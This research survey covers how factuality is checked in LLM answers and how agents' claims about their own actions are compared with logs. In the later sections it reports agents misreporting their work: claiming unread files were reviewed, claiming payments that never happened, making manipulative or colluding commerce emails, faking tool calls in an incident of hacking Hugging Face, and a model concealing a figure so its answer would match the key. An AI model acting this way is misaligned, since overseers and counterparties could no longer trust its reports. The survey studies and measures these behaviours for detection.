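An LLM first splits an answer into claims that can stand alone. For each claim, it writes a search query and sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results. It uses the results to write the next query. After five searches, it reasons over all the results and decides whether they support the claim. For the claim that repairs to the Aldermere bridge will cost £4 million, the first query might be "Aldermere bridge repair cost". If a result mentions repairs "of up to £4 million", the next query could look for a signed contract with a fixed price. If no search finds one, the verdict should be "not supported".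 The original version of this method ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human annotators on 72% of claims. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample was representative, the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all claims (0.28 × 0.76). Agreement with human labels is therefore a weak standard when annotators work quickly and have no expertise in the subject.

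SAFE's main weakness is that Serper returns short snippets, not whole pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE can therefore miss supporting evidence in a table or footnote, or accept a false claim because a snippet is vaguely worded. Their judge downloads full pages and PDFs. After each search, an LLM decides whether the evidence is sufficient or to search again, up to five times. The judge then keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, at most about 1,500 words.

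To test this judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source supports the claim. The new judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The gap between the new judge and SAFE is only about seven claims, which makes it harder to trust than the difference in cost. The new judge took about as long as the OpenAI model and cost roughly a third as much.

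Searching the whole web rather than just Wikipedia may matter little for encyclopedic topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search. The number of claims it labelled supported in each answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's number, and the number labelled not supported correlated at 0.82. But two checkers can produce similar counts while disagreeing about individual claims, and Wikipedia is unlikely to cover narrow subjects such as the piers of a small bridge.

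### Where factuality tests stand

FACTS is a set of four tests from Google, each measuring a different ability. The Parametric test has short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. The Search test has questions that require several steps of web search, and every model uses the same search engine. In the Grounding test, the model receives a document and is scored on whether its long answer stays within that document. The Multimodal test has questions about images. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples and keeps others private so that developers cannot train on them. The overall score is the average accuracy on the four tests.

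In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an overall score of 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on Search, 76.4% on Parametric, 69.0% on Grounding and 46.1% on Multimodal. By late March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as leading on Search (85.6%) and Parametric (78.9%), and GPT-5.2 on Grounding (76.2%). Each of these scores is about two points above the best December score in the same category. Newer models have come out since.

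On the Parametric part of FACTS, o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, against 1.9% for o3, and was right more often when it did answer (64.3% against 58.2%). Plain accuracy rewards guessing, so for an agent whose message another agent will treat as fact, the share of attempted answers that are correct seems more useful, as long as the evaluator also reports how often the agent declined.

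HalluHard tests whether search helps by running two models with and without web search. Comparing a model's scores on Parametric and Search can't show this, because the questions differ. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second LLM plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. In the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each answer and counted a claim as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or did not support it. In programming, a whole answer failed if it contained even one invented package, function or argument. The table gives failure rates in percent.

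| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search lowered the failure rate in six of the eight comparisons, usually by a lot. It raised the rate for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance, given that each rate is based on about 1,500 claims or 600 answers. A true claim with a bad citation counts as a failure, so these rates are not the share of statements that are false. Models without search do very badly on this measure because they have to cite from memory.

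Search greatly reduced wrong references, but unsupported content remained common. On research questions, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate of unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude tended to cite encyclopedic pages. If they are right, part of Claude's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read.

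In the HalluHard subjects that required citations, failures became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers. Agents that read a long shared message history may well repeat errors in the same way, but HalluHard did not test this.

### Checkers made of several agents

Some checkers divide the work between agents. In MAD-Fact, a "clerk" agent extracts the checkable claims and a jury of three agents debates each one. The jurors have different roles, such as critic, news author and member of the public. They speak in turn, can read everything said so far, and share a pool of search results. Under the simplest rules, each juror may search before speaking in the first round, then the jurors respond to each other in the second. A judge agent then takes the majority verdict.

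One debate concerned the claim that the Arctic Ocean covers "about 14.05 million square kilometers", when the figures in the search results ranged from 14.06 to 14.09 million. Two jurors accepted the claim because of the word "about". The critic rejected it in both rounds and was outvoted. A single judge as strict as the critic would have returned the wrong verdict.

Ning and colleagues compared MAD-Fact with SAFE and with FIRE, a method that searches only when the model has low confidence. They used five sets of labelled claims and calculated F1 separately for true and false claims. With GPT-4o-mini, MAD-Fact had the best score in eight of the ten comparisons, including two ties. Most of its leads were a few hundredths. The largest was on false claims in the FELM-WK set, where it scored 0.64 against 0.53 for FIRE and 0.51 for SAFE. With the stronger GPT-4o, the same debate rules did no better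 than SAFE on two of the five sets, so debate may mostly compensate for a weak model.

The team also removed one component at a time. On false claims in the BingCheck set, F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.57 without search, to 0.64 without the second round, and to 0.72 without the different roles. Search therefore mattered more than the second round of debate, and the roles hardly mattered. Using three different models as jurors made the results slightly worse, because the jurors misled each other more often. Another variant ended the debate as soon as the jurors agreed, which saved money but left early mistakes uncorrected. The standard version needs six juror turns per claim, plus searches. Ning and colleagues acknowledge the extra expense but do not give a price per claim.

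A checker that reads an answer before checking it may go along with it. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by hiding the answer from the checker. A "solver" agent answers a question from retrieved documents, and a "proposer" turns the answer into pairs of short questions and answers. A "checker" then answers the short questions using only the documents. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model plays all three parts, and reinforcement learning trains it with a reward of 0 if all the checker's answers match the proposer's, and −1 otherwise.

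After this training, the model's answers were consistent with their sources 75% of the time on two sets of hallucination tests, up from 55%. On FACTS Grounding, the best version rose from 57% to 85%. This score is not comparable with GPT-5.2's leading score in March 2026, which was lower, because Li and colleagues used a different judge and took a majority verdict over eight answers. Their experiments varied the reward, the base model and which parts the training updated, but none isolated the effect of hiding the answer. Hiding it is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is indirect.

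In practice, MARCH checks only numbers. The prompt tells the proposer to write a question for every critical number in the answer, and each reply must be a number without a range or unit. If the solver wrote "repairs will cost £4 million", the proposer would ask for the cost in pounds. A checker reading "may cost up to £4 million" in the source would probably reply 4,000,000, which would match the solver's figure even though the solver dropped "up to". The claim that inspectors found the bridge unsafe contains no number, so no question would test it. Training also favoured asking fewer questions, because each question adds a chance of a mismatch. The number of questions per answer fell steadily until Li and colleagues changed the prompt to require a minimum, such as three.

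A third design assigns some agents a side to argue. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, noticed that LLM judges overlook many errors in fluent summaries, yet can often find the error once told that the summary is unfaithful. In their system, MADISSE, two of four agents are assigned the initial belief that a summary is faithful to its source, and two that it is not. They debate for up to three rounds and may change their minds. If they still disagree, further agents read the arguments and vote. If MADISSE checked the Aldermere writer's text, the agents assigned to "unfaithful" would have to look for a reason, and the missing "up to" is easy to find.

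On summaries of meetings, a single Llama 3 70B judge had a balanced accuracy of 68.2%. Debate without assigned beliefs reached 69.1%, and debate with them reached 75.1%. Across four datasets, assigning beliefs improved on debate alone by 3.5 to 6.6 points. Pooling votes from three separate debates helped further on three of the datasets. MADISSE caught more errors but also rejected more faithful summaries. One debate can require twelve arguments, each written after rereading the document, while a single judge needs one call. MADISSE judged whole summaries, and applying it to every claim in a long report would multiply the computation required. It therefore probably makes most sense for important claims or those on which less compute-intensive checkers disagree.

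Some of the remaining disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text. Linguists examined 770 summary sentences for Koupaee and colleagues and found 131 that a reader could reasonably take as either faithful or unfaithful. One of the team's examples of ambiguity is a news summary that called a converted trawler a "fishing boat". When the team removed ambiguous sentences from the test, balanced accuracy rose from 75.6% to 82.6% for a single judge and from 79.7% to 87.5% for the debate. The word "unsafe" is similarly ambiguous, because an engineer and a newspaper reader may apply different standards. A checker that must choose between two labels will give an arbitrary verdict on such claims, even if more agents are added.

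### Citations in research agents' reports

Research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations. A checker can start from the cited pages instead of searching for evidence, and can check whether each page exists, whether an agent opened it, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Most tests of research agents check only whether cited sources support the agents' claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks do not verify whether cited web addresses exist. A program can easily check this by requesting the address and comparing the page's title with the citation. A failed request does not prove that the agent invented the page, since the owner may have moved or deleted it.

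It is harder to tell from the report whether an agent opened the page. A search result shows a title and a snippet, which is enough to write a plausible citation. The Aldermere writer could cite the inspection report after reading only the search agent's message. The citation would look normal, and only the search agent's log would show whether any agent had opened the inspection report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a 2026 study of deep research systems, addresses the related problem of tracing citation mistakes to the responsible agent.

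Two measures summarise the third question. Citation accuracy, also called citation precision, is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations whose page supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Citation coverage, a form of recall, is the share of claims needing a source that have one:

$$\text{citation coverage} = \frac{\text{claims that need a citation and have one}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

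Suppose the writer's final report makes five claims that need a source. It cites the source document for the opening year, the corroded piers, the unsafe condition and the cost of £4 million, and gives no source for the claim that nobody has inspected the bridge since. The document supports only the first two claims, so citation accuracy is 2 of 4, or 50%, and coverage is 4 of 5, or 80%. If the writer deleted the two citations that don't support their claims but kept the sentences, accuracy would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to 40%, though the report would be no more reliable. An evaluator should therefore report both measures, or use a stricter one that counts the claims with a supporting citation among all claims that need one, which gives 2 of 5 in both versions.

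The wording of the judge's prompt changes what these numbers mean. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge first decides which sentences need a citation, exempting transitions and summaries of claims that already have one. An uncited claim that needs a source gets a recall score of 0. But for precision, the judge checks only whether the cited passage supports "some key points" of the statement. The sentence "repairs will cost £4 million" would pass because the document mentions repairs and £4 million, but a judge that required entailment would reject it.

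DeepResearch Bench (2025) has 100 PhD-level research tasks. It scores report quality and citation accuracy separately. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes citation accuracy as the percentage of correctly supported citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports results ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also reports results from DRACO (2026), which has 100 tasks based on real use of the search company Perplexity. The best system scored only 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy, which were the weakest parts of the reports.

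GPT-5.2 scored lower still on HalluHard's research questions. With web search, the cited source supported 48% of its claims, compared with 70% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The tests differ in tasks, models and judges, so these results do not show that research agents have become worse. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with few citations, and its judge reads full PDFs, which probably exposes errors that a quick look at a web page would miss. Citation accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each source the judge read.

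### When the reference is missing, outdated or contradictory

A claim may be true even if a checker finds no evidence for it. For FACTS Parametric, human annotators marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they could find nothing to support it, or if sources disagreed. This is a reasonable way to build a test, since it only removes doubtful questions, but using the same rule to score agents would penalize them for finding obscure facts. A checker that returns "not verifiable" should record which searches it ran, so that a reader can see how thorough the search was.

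The problem disappears only when the evaluator controls everything the claims are about. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses artificial worlds as its reference, so the evaluator can settle every claim about them. In the twelve hardest settings, which the benchmark's designers picked because many models failed in them, o3 had the lowest average error rate, at 15.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had 17.1% and 17.8% with thinking switched on.

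Web pages can also change after an agent reads them. Suppose an agent correctly reports corrosion in two piers, and a week later the county updates the count on its page to three. A checker that searches the live web would then mark a faithful claim as contradicted. FACTS Search reduces this risk by keeping only questions whose answers human raters expected to stay the same for five years. Agents doing real work can't be limited to such questions, because they often deal with prices, schedules and recent events. Their evaluator should instead save the text of each page when an agent opens it. The evaluator can then use the saved copy to determine whether the claim was faithful, and a new search to check separately whether it is still true.

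Sources conflict more often than most checking procedures allow for. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a fact, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements, and scores how likely a contradiction is. A person then checks the suspicious cases. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and the researchers confirmed 23 as real contradictions, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million facts. The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

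Wikipedia contradicts itself about when the French title of Duke of Châtellerault was created. A table in one article gives 1492, but the text of the same article gives 1515, and another article shows that the first duke was born in 1492. A checker that stops at the first matching evidence will find the table and label "1492" as supported. FEVEROUS, a widely used set of claims for testing fact-checkers, contains this error. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in that dataset conflict with something else in Wikipedia, so a checker can be marked wrong for finding the better source.

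Automatic detection of such conflicts is still unreliable. On 478 hand-checked test facts, CLAIRE had the highest AUROC of the systems tested, 75.1%, which means it scored a contradicted fact above a consistent one about three times out of four. It works better as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

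Agents in a multi-agent system can easily retrieve conflicting passages. If one search agent reads the table and another reads the article text, the first will report 1492 and the second 1515, both faithfully to their sources. A checker that retrieves only one of the two passages will mark the other agent's claim as wrong. To avoid this, the checker should keep searching after the first match, at least for claims on which agents disagree, and return a separate "sources conflict" verdict with both passages attached.

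## Checking what agents say they did against the logs

Checking a claim about an agent's own actions requires the log of its run. If the Aldermere search agent tells the writer, "I read the whole inspection report and searched for later inspections," a web search could at most confirm that the report exists. When a buyer agent writes "I have paid you", the evidence is in the payment ledger.

### From a claim to an event

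The checker extracts the claim about an action, identifies an event that would make it true, and looks for that event in the log. To confirm "I read the whole inspection report", the checker needs to find one or more tool results that together contain the report's full text. A call to open the file is not enough, because the call may have failed or returned only the first page. If the search agent gave the reading to a subagent, the results will be in the subagent's log, and a checker that has only the main log will wrongly reject the claim.

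Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with their logs. Three of their cases show the procedure. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposal to merge a set of code changes.)

| Claim in the report | Event that would make it true | What the log contained |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | A test run without failures | Text searches of the test files, but no test run |
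| "Created PR #117." | A command that creates a pull request | Commands that inspect an automated check, but none that creates a pull request |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A commit after the merge | The merge, three edits, a commit and a push |

A denial such as "I did not modify the config" is true if the log records no change to that file.

An event missing from a complete log is stronger evidence against a claim than a web search that finds nothing. If an agent says "I searched for later inspections" and its complete log contains no such search, the log contradicts the claim. A claim to have done work that the agent's log shows it did not do is called an overclaim. If the log has gaps, the verdict should be "not verifiable" instead.

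### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks. In each task, an agent has to review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks are planning a software team's next work period, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested, the tools work normally, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

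Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools. Four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

To decide whether an agent had read a file, the team listed the lines found only in that file. The file counted as read if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool result, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or printed it in bulk. Seeing the filename did not count. The test is very lenient because one line is enough, even if the file has hundreds. In 17.8% of the runs that passed it for every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. The test therefore misses many superficial reviews, but an agent that fails it almost certainly did not read the file.

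Claude Opus 4.8 then received each agent's report and a list of the files that agent had and hadn't read, and judged what the report claimed about coverage. Because the log already showed what the agent had read, the LLM judge only had to interpret the report.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 27.5%, it did not make that claim but did not disclose the gap either, and in the remaining 19.6% it disclosed the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. A claim-level score would count only the explicit claims, which can distort comparisons between models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok also left the gap undisclosed, without claiming completeness, in 65.9%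 of its incomplete reviews. Opus 5 never did this, so Grok was misleading more often overall (75.6%).

The tasks also contained planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Before running any agents, the team recorded every line needed to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it once they removed it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

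These rates probably do not apply to agents' work in general. The team used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Work done by subagents

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models on the same tasks under two conditions, with 600 runs in each. They told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in one condition and to do everything itself in the other. They collected the subagents' logs and counted a file as read if any agent in the run had read it.

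| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files read, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, average per run | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with unread files | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. That is true of the reviews that remained incomplete, but delegation also changed which reviews those were. Agents that delegated may have completed many of the reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap. The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows that a user was less likely to receive a misleading report when the agent had to delegate.

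An evaluator who pools all the agents' logs can check whether the system as a whole did the work, but not which agent introduced a false claim. If a subagent reads 30 of 40 files but tells the lead agent that it read them all, and the lead agent repeats this to the user, the evaluator needs the subagent's message and its separate log to find the source of the error.

Before publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 objected that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. According to its review, internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic printed the review, called it "broadly reasonable", and plans to cover multi-agent settings in future.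 The card shows that people at Anthropic had noticed the behaviour, but it does not give a rate.

Anthropic scores "false completion claims", which it defines as claiming that a task is "complete, successful, or verified when it is not". The score comes from an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions per model, in which an investigator model sets up scenarios and a judge model rates the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures. Because the scores depend on the choice of scenarios, Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Opus 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models, or better, on the audit's measures of misleading users, with a large improvement in disclosing its own bad or lazy work. It also had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models in OverclaimBench. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have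 completed tasks.

After OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company tried to reduce such claims by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for reporting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after that change, yet they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped with impossible tasks. The OverclaimBench tasks are possible but tedious, and training a model to report that it can't do a task may not teach it to report that it didn't finish one.

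### Payments that never happened

When agents act for different parties, a false claim about an action can cost the other side money. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which competing agents each run a vending-machine business for a year. The agents set prices, buy stock, and can send each other money or products. The emails came from 20 runs with 13 models, and the agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

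An LLM sorted the emails into categories and then extracted claims about identity, prices, cash balances, inventory and past actions. Ordinary code compared each claim with the simulator's event log. The study left out claims about an agent's balance during the day. Balances change constantly, so comparing these claims with a single logged value had marked too many honest statements as false. Evaluators of other systems will face the same problem with any quantity that changes faster than the log records it.

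12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of these, or roughly 8% of all emails, contained false factual claims. Most of the false claims concerned past actions, including 137 claims about payments and 70 about product transfers.

The agents could have checked every false payment claim, because a banking tool showed them their balance and recent transactions. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at this ledger within the previous simulated day. No tool listed past inventory transfers, so the agents had to rely on their own notes and context. The evaluators had no transfer log either and had to infer transfers from changes in inventory, so they probably missed some false transfer claims.

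The study offers little evidence that requiring agents to check the ledger before they write would reduce false claims. Among claims that an agent had checked immediately before sending the email, 44.1% were false, compared with 29.1% of the others. This may be because agents check more often when a situation is complicated, and the difference was no longer statistically clear after Li and colleagues adjusted for claim type and model. A stricter rule would have software compare the sentence with the ledger before the email is sent, but nobody has tested this in the simulation.

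Li and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with two other judge models. The share of problem emails was 11.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.4% with GPT-5.6 Terra, close to the original 12.6%. The judges agreed less on which emails to flag. Of 472 disagreements, 339 arose because one judge had not extracted a claim that another had. When two judges extracted comparable claims, the code returned the same verdict in all but two cases.

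Imperfect extraction tends to produce an undercount, because omitting a claim can only hide an error. Suppose an agent writes in an email, "I paid you $50 yesterday and have 40 cans left," and the extractor lists only the cans. The code never looks up the payment, so if that claim is false, it goes unnoticed. Counting every email that any of the three judges flagged raises the rate to 16.6%.

The argument doesn't cover claims that the extractor distorts, such as by recording the wrong amount, since these could cause false alarms. In a manual check of 46 claims, the extraction and lookup had handled 40 correctly. One of the researchers also labelled 50 emails by hand. The first-stage classifier agreed with 92% of those labels but caught only 57% of the emails that the researcher considered misaligned. The samples are small, but they suggest that the true rate is higher than 12.6%.

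### Work reports from coding agents

Two studies from late 2026 examined reports that coding agents wrote for real developers. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded coding sessions. Its contributors opted in and worked on public code, so the sessions may not represent work inside companies.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. One author labelled the claims using the logs, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. This definition is broader than overclaiming, since some of these claims could turn out to be true.

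Yang and colleagues classified the problems using a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Two authors coded the claims independently. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

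| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after a push to a branch that the pull request did not use |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do files, when the directory held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check covered an older version |

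The shares describe errors that users noticed, and users probably overlook a wrong count more easily than a feature that does not work. The audio example is especially relevant to multi-agent systems. A delegated assessment had suggested that an audio stream might not be receiving sound, and the final report stated this as fact. The Aldermere analyst made the same error by dropping "may" and "up to" from the repair cost.

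In most of these examples, the agent had done something real. It had pushed code, and a health check had passed. A checker that looks for any push would accept "Done" even if the code went to the wrong branch. The checker needs to read the original request as well as the log to confirm that the agent pushed to the branch that the pull request uses.

An LLM can check agents' claims against the logs fairly well if it has detailed instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that runs on GPT-6 Astra and looks for the four kinds of error in the table. On 2,356 labelled claims, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from excessive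 strictness. In one session, an installation command had succeeded, and the agent reported that the command had generated a certain file, which it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because no later command had confirmed that the file existed.

In the second study, a weaker checker accepted many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions and used simple rules to match claims with logged actions, for example by looking for the same filename. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the claims that the rules could not place. The researchers then labelled 99 of those claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found support in the log for 36%, while the model had accepted 67%. Agreement between the two was low (kappa 0.19), and most of the model's errors were accepting claims that the log did not support. The researchers therefore consider their estimate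 that 35.3% of claims were unsupported to be probably too low, and draw no other conclusions from it.

The two checkers differed in more than the underlying model. Haiku judged only the claims that the rules had failed to match, which were presumably harder than average. It also saw only a list of candidate actions, whereas FaithDetector could use the full record of what came before the report. The results still show, from just 99 hand-labelled claims, that an evaluator can't assume an LLM will compare a report with a log correctly.

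Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did draw conclusions from measures that depended less on the failed step. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the actions in the log. Some shortening is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More surprisingly, when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. The comparison is crude, because it reduces every step to one of six types, such as reading or writing. But the result is a good reason never to accept an agent's plan as evidence of what the agent did.

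### Linking claims to their evidence

A long session can have hundreds of log entries, but a reviewer may need only four of them to check a claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that organises the log into a graph so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to its evidence.

The graph has three layers. The bottom layer contains Trace Records, which are messages, tool calls, results and times that ordinary code copies from the session. In the middle layer, Evidence Nodes group related records, such as a command and its output. They also represent artifacts, which are files, tables, plots and other objects a reviewer can open. In the top layer, Workflow Nodes group the evidence into phases of work, such as inspecting data, checking a result or stating a conclusion. Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a step *uses* or *produces* an artifact, a change is *checked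 by* a test, and a finding *supports* a claim.

For the Aldermere search agent, a reviewer could start from the claim that two piers are corroded and follow a *supports* link to the step in which the agent opened the inspection report. A *uses* link would lead from that step to the report itself. If the claim "no later inspections exist" had no *supports* link, the reviewer would know to check whether the agent had searched for later inspections, and might find no record of a search.

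Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data. In the other, it added a function to a software library. The first version of the function passed its tests, but the agent then noticed that it had not handled missing nodes, fixed this, and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, while LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

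Only the bottom layer, which holds the original records, is fully reliable. A model groups and links the records, and it can make mistakes. A missing link may mean that the model overlooked the evidence, and a *supports* link means only that the model classified the evidence as sufficient. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible. They report no error rate for the links and have not tested whether the same session produces the same graph twice. LEDGER looks useful for finding evidence quickly, but a verdict should rest on the original records.

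Agents must also not be able to alter the records. Smyth and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Software outside the agents' control should therefore write the log. For important actions, an evaluator can also check with the other system involved, such as the bank or the code host.

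### False claims and intent

Some claims about work have no corresponding event in the logs. In the proof-review task of OverclaimBench, agents read a proof with a defective step, restated the step in its correct form, and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. The log records that the proof was in the agent's context, but not whether the agent checked it or reconstructed a familiar argument from memory. The missed defect suggests the latter.

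A log also can't show why a claim is false. An agent that writes "I have paid you" without having paid may be lying, may have lost track of what it did, or may have confused an intended payment with a completed one. Li and colleagues looked for intent in summaries of the agents' reasoning. Their main judge found no explicit intention to mislead in any of the 131 false-claim emails that had a summary. The other two judges found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. These counts are minimums, because an agent's intention may not appear in the summary. The main judge also found 69 emails that had passed as harmless but in which the reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation.

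Occasionally, a model states in its reasoning text that it will hide something. While monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic found a case in which the model calculated 3,300 as the answer to a multiple-choice question, but 3,300 was not one of the options. The model guessed which option the answer key contained and presented about 3,600 as the result of the calculation. It wrote in its reasoning that showing one of the figures would reveal the inconsistency, and that it would leave that figure out. Anthropic saw misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

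Training could also lead agents to overclaim without any intention to deceive in a particular run. Smyth and colleagues suggest that because graders can't tell whether an agent did the work, they may reward reports that look complete, though the experiments did not test this. An evaluator who has only the log should therefore record that an agent claimed to have made a payment that is not in the ledger, without calling the claim a lie.

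## Comparing claims across repeated runs

An evaluator who has neither a source nor a log for a claim can run the model again and check whether the claim recurs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each one partly at random from the likely options. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Because Messi appears so often in training data, "footballer" gets most of the probability, and nearly every run will produce it. If the sentence begins "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the runs will differ. Invented claims therefore tend to vary more between runs than claims the model learned in training.

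### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT takes one answer from a model, generates $N$ more from the same prompt, and has an LLM judge whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. For sentence $i$ and new answer $n$, let $x_i^n$ be 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judge's reply is unclear. The sentence's score is the average:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

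A score of 0 means that every new answer supports the sentence, and 1 means that none does.

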